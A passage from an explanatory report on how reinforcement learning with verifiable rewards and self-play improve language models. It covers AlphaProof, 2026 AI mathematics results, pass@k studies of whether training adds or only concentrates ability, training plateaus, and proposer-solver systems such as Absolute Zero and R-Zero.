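The method in the last row used a thousand times as much computation as 12 hours of search and solved about 15 percentage points more of the problems. It is unclear how much of this gain came from learning, because there was no search that used as much computation for comparison. Results also varied widely by subject. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the IMO problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

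For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini produced hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five, after two to three days of training on each. One of them was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The two programs together scored 28 out of 42 points, which would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold.

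These proofs demonstrate ability, but they are not discoveries as AlphaTensor's methods are, because the people who set olympiad problems already know how to solve them. Hubert and colleagues also pointed out that such problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often requires inventing new ones.

A year later, a general-purpose OpenAI language model scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal proof tools. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the team also extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours.

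### The results of 2026

General-purpose models began to settle well-known open problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results ranging from how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space to the security of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at the company's prices for its Sol model.

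OpenAI began training the model behind its next results on 28 August, according to its announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Four days later, it set many copies of the model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. They solved one within 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Four days is very short for training such a model from scratch, so it was probably built on an earlier one.

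On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by this model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one copy of the model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

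OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. Results that build on each other can pass on mistakes as well as discoveries. Lean catches such errors before other results can build on them, but only about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *… and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

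The same collection settled how the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size, a question AlphaTensor had approached through small matrices. A method that multiplies $n\times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications can be applied recursively to blocks of larger matrices, so that multiplying very large $N\times N$ matrices takes about $N^{\log_n R}$ operations. The exponent is 2.807 for Strassen's method and 2.778 for AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications. Theorists had already lowered it to about 2.37 with impractical methods, and many expected the limit to be 2. OpenAI's model found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and then proved that no method can do better. With this method, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 7 for Strassen's method.

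*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper of 24 November that completed the result. AlphaTensor could not have produced the second half of the result, because its game rewards finding a short method, and failing to find a shorter one does not prove that none exists.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed. *AI-assisted proof of the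 Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted its next major result, a much shorter paper of five pages, signed by Claude. It addresses the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the zero point, into itself. The axis of a turning globe is a similar case, because it stays where it is while most other lines through the centre move. The paper presents a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace. The mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant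 subspace problem?* (December 2026) that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers.

### How much of this the loops explain

AlphaTensor's training data contained no human solutions, so nearly everything it found came from its own games and the random puzzles. Tests of AlphaProof before and during reinforcement learning show how much this training added to what the network had learned from people. No comparable tests are public for the models behind the autumn results. OpenAI's October announcement describes the computation used on the problems and includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't explain how the company trained the model. There also appears to be no published account of the training behind Anthropic's two proofs.

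Reinforcement learning probably contributed to all of them, since OpenAI used it for its olympiad model and RLVR is a standard way to train models to reason. But these models were also trained on a vast amount of human mathematics, and a proof may use known techniques that nobody had thought to combine. The short thinking times suggest that most of OpenAI's October results did not depend on a huge search, so much of the necessary ability must already have been in the weights. It is unclear whether that ability came from human papers, the model's own checked attempts or text by earlier models.

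To separate these influences, a developer could give the same open problems and thinking time to a version of the model saved before reinforcement learning. If the earlier version solved far fewer, the loop would account for much of the later model's success. It would still be hard to tell which influence the ideas in a particular proof came from.

Before the Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's reply that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. OpenAI thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its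 products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. A model's training may therefore include unpublished human work as well as published literature, and even its developer may not know how much that work helped.

OpenAI's rule on credit is that naming a person as the author of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was produced. The rule covers authorship but doesn't address where the model got its ideas.

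### Proofs, understanding and successors

On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the companies' race to solve famous problems. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that using such problems as a benchmark harms the field. Mathematicians value a solution largely because finding one has usually required new understanding, which is the underlying goal. A machine may solve a problem without providing that understanding.

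The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced two months later, is an extreme case. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Anyone can now use the theorem itself. Many earlier results that depended on assuming the hypothesis no longer need that assumption, and a Lean proof can cite the theorem without anyone having read the proof's 17 million lines. But any new technique in those lines will help with other problems only if a person or a program extracts it.

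People have already built on some of the other results that models found. Within weeks of OpenAI's faster method for matrix multiplication, Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI lists five papers by mathematicians and computer scientists that followed its disproof of Erdős's conjecture, including one showing that the well-known sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

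It is less clear whether models have done the same. AlphaTensor trained on its own finished games, and AlphaProof on its own proofs, so later checkpoints did learn from what earlier ones had found. No developer is known to have trained a successor on any of the 2026 results, but this could easily happen without an announcement, because the manuscripts and the Lean code are public and developers collect such text for training. Even if a successor trained on them solved more problems, something else might have caused the improvement. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the new proofs and one without, and compare them on problems where the proofs' techniques should help.

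## Fixed problem sets: new ability, concentrated ability and plateaus

Researchers have run many before-and-after tests on smaller models, using problems with known answers, although no such tests are public for the models behind the 2026 proofs. They disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or just makes it reliably solve problems it already solved occasionally. If RLVR can only improve reliability, a lineage that learns only from its own checked answers will never solve a problem that its base model could not have solved with enough attempts.

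### Counting what a model can solve

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, so its average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has an 87% chance of solving B. Its average pass@100 is therefore about 0.93, compared with 0.50 for the trained model. The base model has the higher average whenever both models get at least seven attempts per problem.

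Nobody knows the true value of $p$, so researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 0.53. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the simpler formula gives 0.49, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

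A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

### The case that training only concentrates ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with 7 billion to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They assumed that a model already has the ability to solve a problem if it finds a correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

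The next premise is that trained models answer more questions correctly than their base models when each gets one attempt per question, but fewer when each gets many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. The table shows results, in percent, for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back for testing.

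| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The loss at 256 attempts is small compared with the gain at one attempt, but it grows steadily and amounts to roughly 43 of the 821 test problems.

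Yue and colleagues then looked at which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

They also checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model, based on the average probability the model gives to each token. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, about as low as the base model's own more typical solutions. This evidence is the weakest part of the case because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems. An average over a thousand tokens can also hide one very unlikely step that the rest of the solution depends on.

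Distillation gave a different result. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect new ability, and the small models could learn more than they had through RLVR.

Yue and colleagues attributed this limit on RLVR, which AlphaGo Zero did not face, to the enormous number of possible texts. A Go program can start from random moves and still finish a game, but random text almost never solves an equation. A language model therefore has to rely on its earlier training to produce anything worth rewarding, and its attempts rarely stray far from that training.

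*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar result from a practical project. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The developers considered this decisive for their method and cancelled a longer training run, but they had not tested the longer training recipes whose inventors claim better results.

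### Guesses, and gains hidden in an average

A count of correct final answers can include lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check whether rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, which left 18 of the 30, and read the model's reasoning on those it seldom solved. The base model had solved seven problems with a success rate below 5%. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had sound solutions for four out of six. These samples are tiny, but on a set of grade-school problems, 24 of the base model's 25 rare successes also had sound reasoning. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a guess hardly ever passes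 a full set of tests, and base models overtook trained ones there too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if a language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on AIME. Guessing therefore explains some of the base models' gains in mathematics at large numbers of attempts, although this result depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

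*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised a different objection, that a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others, and the average shows only the net change. A small increase in the success rate $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For 256 attempts, this multiplier falls from 256 when $p$ is zero to less than a trillionth when $p$ is one in eight. RLVR typically makes 8 or 16 attempts at a problem, so if even one succeeds, pass@256 is probably close to 1 already. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 noticeably, but it can still narrow the model's range of methods and leave it unable to solve other problems.

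Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems no longer were. Chance moves some problems in both directions, so a second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. With GRPO, which scores attempts against each other, the model would have learned nothing from these problems. Their version gave each failure a score of −1, which made the model less likely to repeat its mistakes and more likely to try something else.

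They turned this into a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. With 256 attempts per problem, the resulting model matched or beat the base model on all four tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. The model trained with GRPO solved two fewer problems on that test than the base model.

### Longer training and problems that the base model never solved

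NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run on more varied tasks. The researchers started with a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They trained it on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, in eight stages that took about 16,000 GPU hours. Its average score rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles.

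Part of the gain on puzzles came from correcting the format of the answers. The starting model kept using the format for mathematics problems instead of the one the puzzles required, so it failed even simple arithmetic until training soon fixed the error. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress.

The same team's *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) compared the models at many values of k. It reports that the trained model did better throughout, even on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt, and that longer training helped. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a later analysis of several trained models including a second version of ProRL, is less favourable. It divides the gains from RLVR into finishing an answer within the length limit, getting it right more often, and solving problems that were previously out of reach. The last gain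 was very small. On some problems, the starting model had no correct answers but had run out of space in some attempts. Given 64,000 tokens, it solved some of those that the trained model got right, though fewer than half. The researchers checked 57 such problems where a single step decided the outcome. In 56 of them, the starting model had written the decisive step somewhere in its attempts.

Other experiments deliberately use tasks that the starting model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes families of artificial programming problems that models could not solve even with many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy suddenly climbed to almost 100%. The researchers had first given partial credit so that the model could learn something before it solved a whole problem. These results are some of the strongest evidence for new ability, partly because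 the problems were artificial and the model is unlikely to have seen their solutions on the web.

*KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions by searching through documents. Before training, the researchers removed every question that the model had answered correctly in all 16 attempts or in none. After training, the model could answer some of the removed questions that it had failed all 16 times. But a model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the original model could probably have answered some of those questions with more attempts. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) examines software tasks that the base model always failed and the trained model solved at least once. This selection leaves out tasks that only the base model solved, so it cannot show whether training increased the total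 number of tasks solved.

The starting point also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to checkpoints of a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning mostly concentrated ability the model already had. However, the test is easier to pass with 32 attempts than with the 128, 256 or 1,024 that Yue and colleagues typically allowed.

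Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to supply the successes a model was missing. They had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability, chose 20 problems near that limit, and fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to them before running GRPO. They did this three times. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. A few examples were enough for reinforcement learning to build on, but the solutions came from the teacher, so this does not show that a lineage can get past its limit alone.

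### How reliable steps add up to new solutions

A long solution succeeds only if every step is correct. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time, about one attempt in 9,500 succeeds, and 256 attempts have less than a 3% chance of including a correct one. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, 35% of attempts at the whole problem succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this multiplication of success rates to explain how RLVR can make unsolvable problems solvable without teaching the model any new steps.

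This reconciles much of the evidence. The base model may have written every step that the trained model uses, as *What Outcome RL Buys* found, and still have had no practical chance of combining them all. Whether the result counts as a new ability then depends partly on how the term is defined. The important result for a lineage is that the next model can solve problems on which its predecessor would have earned no reward, and so can learn from them.

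*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a model's success rate on a collection of simulated robot tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%. Partway through training, before the model had practised any of the collection's long tasks, its success rate on those had already risen from 0.4% to 39%. A robot that succeeds 1.6% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, then, much of this ability was there from the start, but a robot that fails 98% of the time has no practical use.

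The theory of "sharpening" gives the idea of concentrated ability a mathematical form. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, considered a model with no outside verifier, which has to judge its own answers. In the simplest version, it prefers the complete answer to which it gives the highest probability:

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y\ \log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

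That answer may still have a low probability, in which case the model would have to produce many answers to find it. A sharpened model gives that answer most of the probability. Training has done the searching in advance, as it does in AlphaGo Zero, but has added no information about the question.

The cost of sharpening depends on how rare the best answers are, which the theory measures by

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

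If the best answer to every question has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this number is 1,000, and a method that samples answers and keeps the best needs on the order of 1,000 attempts. Huang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can sometimes do better by exploring actively. RLVR differs from their setting because its verifier supplies outside information, and a model's most probable answer may be wrong. In both settings, however, rare successes take many attempts to find.

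*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this in small, controlled experiments where a model has to learn to switch to a different action after failing. Whether it learned depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to contain a success with the new action, a number researchers can estimate before training. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 16 attempts in each group, about 160 groups in 10,000 would contain a success. Each success strengthened the same general habit of switching, even across tasks with different rules, so successes on one task helped with others. Predictions based on the expected number of groups with a success were less reliable outside the range of training settings used to fit them.

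A model may also learn the wrong method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in simple cases, a poor base model can get permanently stuck. If the model often uses a faulty method that sometimes gives the right answer, that method can lead to more rewards than the correct one, and training strengthens the faulty method.

### Why training levels off

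GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures, so a fixed set of problems gradually runs out of useful ones. In groups of 16 attempts, about 98% contain only failures when the success rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 85% contain only successes when it is 99%. In Chen and colleagues' training run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass through the set, the success rate rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed around 72% on new ones. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points.

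NVIDIA's team sped up training by skipping problems on which the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. Skipping problems does not add useful ones, so some developers have their models write new problems.

A pass-or-fail result also carries very little information. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average information in one result is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is one half, and is about 0.011 bits when $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts therefore contained at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 660 kilobytes, even though a single attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. It is hard to see how a model could learn mathematics from scratch from so little, but it may be enough for choosing among methods the model already has. AlphaGo Zero also received only one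 result per game, but its search gave it 362 target probabilities for every position.

The entropy of a choice among any number of options is the sum of $-p_i\log_2 p_i$ over all of them. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.08 bits if one of the words has a probability of 99%. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy during training. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 60% of its attempts at a problem and another in 10%. The first is rewarded six times as often, so training keeps strengthening it until the second hardly ever appears. The model then stops solving problems that only the second method can solve, and GRPO has less to compare because all the attempts look alike.

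NVIDIA's team found that making the model's attempts more random delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.4 helped, because a word with a probability of 0.01 could then rise to 0.014 in one round of updates instead of 0.012. GRPO's penalty for moving away from a saved copy of the model also helped, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that after a few hundred steps this penalty can outweigh the reward and stall learning. When progress stopped or scores fell, NVIDIA's team replaced the saved copy with a recent version of the model and reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps track of past updates. One such reset rescued a run whose programming scores had suddenly dropped.

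Lost variety explains only part of the fall in pass@k. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's.

The size of the model also sets a limit. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how success on held-out problems grows with computation $C$. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

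$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate before training, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields 91% of the possible gain, and ten times that amount adds only another 8%. Many details of the training method changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling. Models that could write longer answers had higher ceilings, and so did larger models, as larger networks did in Connect Four and Pentago. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes levelled off at a lower success rate than others. A curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU hours predicted the second half well.

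Methods that retrain on correct answers in separate rounds can get worse instead of levelling off. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds with a 1.5-billion-weight model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Over the first three rounds, STaR's accuracy went from 38.1% to 36.0%, 37.8% and 38.5%, barely a gain, while ReST-EM's rose to 45.5%. Accuracy later fell under both methods.

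Zhong and colleagues blame an excess of easy questions. Even a larger model with 7 billion weights failed all ten attempts at more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 training questions, while easy questions produced many correct answers. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, since each question had four options and ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Their method recovers usable reasoning from failed attempts and discards repetitive solutions. With it, performance kept improving over all five rounds, though by less each time.

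A model can plateau before it has learned all it can from its problems. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving. They also trained a second copy of the model as a verifier that points out mistakes. A model often cannot find an error in its own solution unless it has a correct one to compare it with. The verifier therefore learned to make, without seeing a correct solution, the comments it would have made if it had seen one.

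Wu and Raghunathan then resumed training the first model, which now revised its solutions using the verifier's comments. The reward still depended only on the final answer. When they tested the model without the verifier, its first-attempt success rate had risen from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard test problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, which the original Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 attempts. The same amount of additional RLVR brought no improvement.

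The trained verifier contributed little to this gain. Across both groups of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the verifier's comments, and to 29.8% when the model commented on its own work without seeing a correct solution. The verifier made more difference when the model could also revise its answers during the test. After 20 rounds of revision, the success rate was 43.3% with the verifier's comments and 39.4% with the model's own.

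## Models that set their own problems

A fixed set of problems teaches a model less and less as it learns to solve them. A mathematics problem doesn't get harder, so someone has to write the next one. A board game stays useful much longer because a program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength. Whenever its attack improves, it has a stronger attack to defend against. The opponent tries to win, which makes the game difficult, and the rules determine the winner whatever the opponent does. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make challenges harder as language models improve, by having the models play games or write their own problems.

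### Language models playing games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three games in which one side's gain is the other's loss: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a miniature form of poker with three cards. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the result of the game was the only reward.

For comparison, they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It won none of its games after 16 training steps and 62.5% after 384, and its progress levelled off once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%. This shows that the opponent kept pace, but not that the model kept improving, because a model that had stopped improving would also win half its games against its past self.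 Results against the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash are better evidence of progress. Across six different games, three of them new to the model, its average win rate rose from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%.

A model that plays both sides needs a correction for unequal roles. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so winning from that side says less about the quality of the moves. The training therefore scores each result against a running average for that game and role:

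$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

$R_p$ is the result for player $p$, from −1 to 1, and $b_{G,p}$ is the average result for that player's role in game $G$. If first players average 0.4 and second players −0.4, subtracting the average means a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without separate averages for each role, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

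The training included no mathematics problems, yet Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, improved from an average of 32.4% to 42.9% on six mathematics tests. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 42.0%. Such a tiny game can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so the training probably made it better at using what it already knew. Results from other models support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only about 2 points in mathematics, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4. Imitation achieved part of the same gain as self-play when Qwen3-4B-Base was fine-tuned on 25,000 games by a larger model, which raised its mathematics average to 38.1%.

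People still chose the games and supplied their rules. Few of the subjects a developer might want a model to learn are contests between equals.

### A proposer and a solver

In asymmetric self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to solve them. Both usually start as copies of the same model, and in some systems one model does both jobs throughout, with different instructions for each.

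Developers reward the proposer for writing problems of middling difficulty, because it could write impossible problems if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, or trivial ones if it were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded. In *Position*, the slides for a conference paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is no longer self-play in the strict sense, because the two roles are not playing a zero-sum game. They compare it to a curriculum that the model designs for itself.

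Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, measured difficulty by having the solver attempt each problem several times. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem earns 0.875 if it is solved once, 0.5 if it is solved four times, and 0 if it is solved every time or not at all. The formula therefore favours the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

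Each problem in Absolute Zero consists of a short Python program, an input and an output. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to find the correct output, rejects programs that fail or give different results when run twice, and later checks the solver's answer. The researchers supplied one example to start the loop, a program that returns its input unchanged.

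Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already specialised in programming, improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. Its average across the two subjects was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. In mathematics alone, the best of those models scored higher, at 45.8%. The "zero" in the name means that no problems were collected for this training. The base model had still learned from human text and code, and people chose the programming language, the three types of task and the rewards.

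R-Zero, another system from 2025, does without the interpreter. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, describe how its proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language and its solver answers each one several times. The most common answer then serves as the correct one. If a share $s$ of the attempts agree on it, the proposer earns

$$R_{\text{uncertainty}}=\min(s,\,1-s)$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, and a question with so much disagreement is also one where the most common answer is less likely to be right. R-Zero takes almost nothing from outside the model, so nothing corrects a mistake that most of the attempts share.

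Other systems draw on material that people have written. *SPICE* (2025) bases its problems on a large collection of web documents. These give the proposer facts to work from, so it is less likely to invent them, and the two roles no longer start with exactly the same information. Self-play SWE-RL similarly builds programming tasks from existing software repositories.

### Why the loops stall

R-Zero's gains did not last. Li and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds but fell to 42.9 by the fifth. On a model twice the size, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.1.

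The researchers traced the decline to repeated questions. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch but doesn't compare a batch with earlier rounds. It also misses questions that differ in wording but need the same solution, such as a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits rewritten as one about vehicles and wheels. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 71% of new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84% later.

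R-Diverse, a modified version of this method, keeps a record of earlier questions. A separate programming model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if the program resembles those for earlier questions. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget how to answer them. R-Diverse scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, but the share of repeated questions fell only from 59% to 53%. Five rounds are too few to show whether the improvement would last.

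*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of loop to teach models to call software tools, such as a flight search. The proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the correct call. Over three rounds, the average score of a model with 1.5 billion weights on five tests rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. The best version trained on human-curated examples scored 46.1%. Over five rounds, the smaller models peaked around the third and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while a model with 3 billion weights was still improving after the fifth.

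The proposer has to keep learning too. Freezing it at the start lowered the 1.5-billion-weight model's final score to 41.7%. Using one set of weights for both roles lowered it to 30.4%, although Absolute Zero had worked with a single model. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two roles, since the proposer has to explore many kinds of request while the solver has to be precise. People still controlled much of the problem design by specifying the subject areas, how often each should appear, and the number of tools and calls.

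### Self-Guided Self-Play

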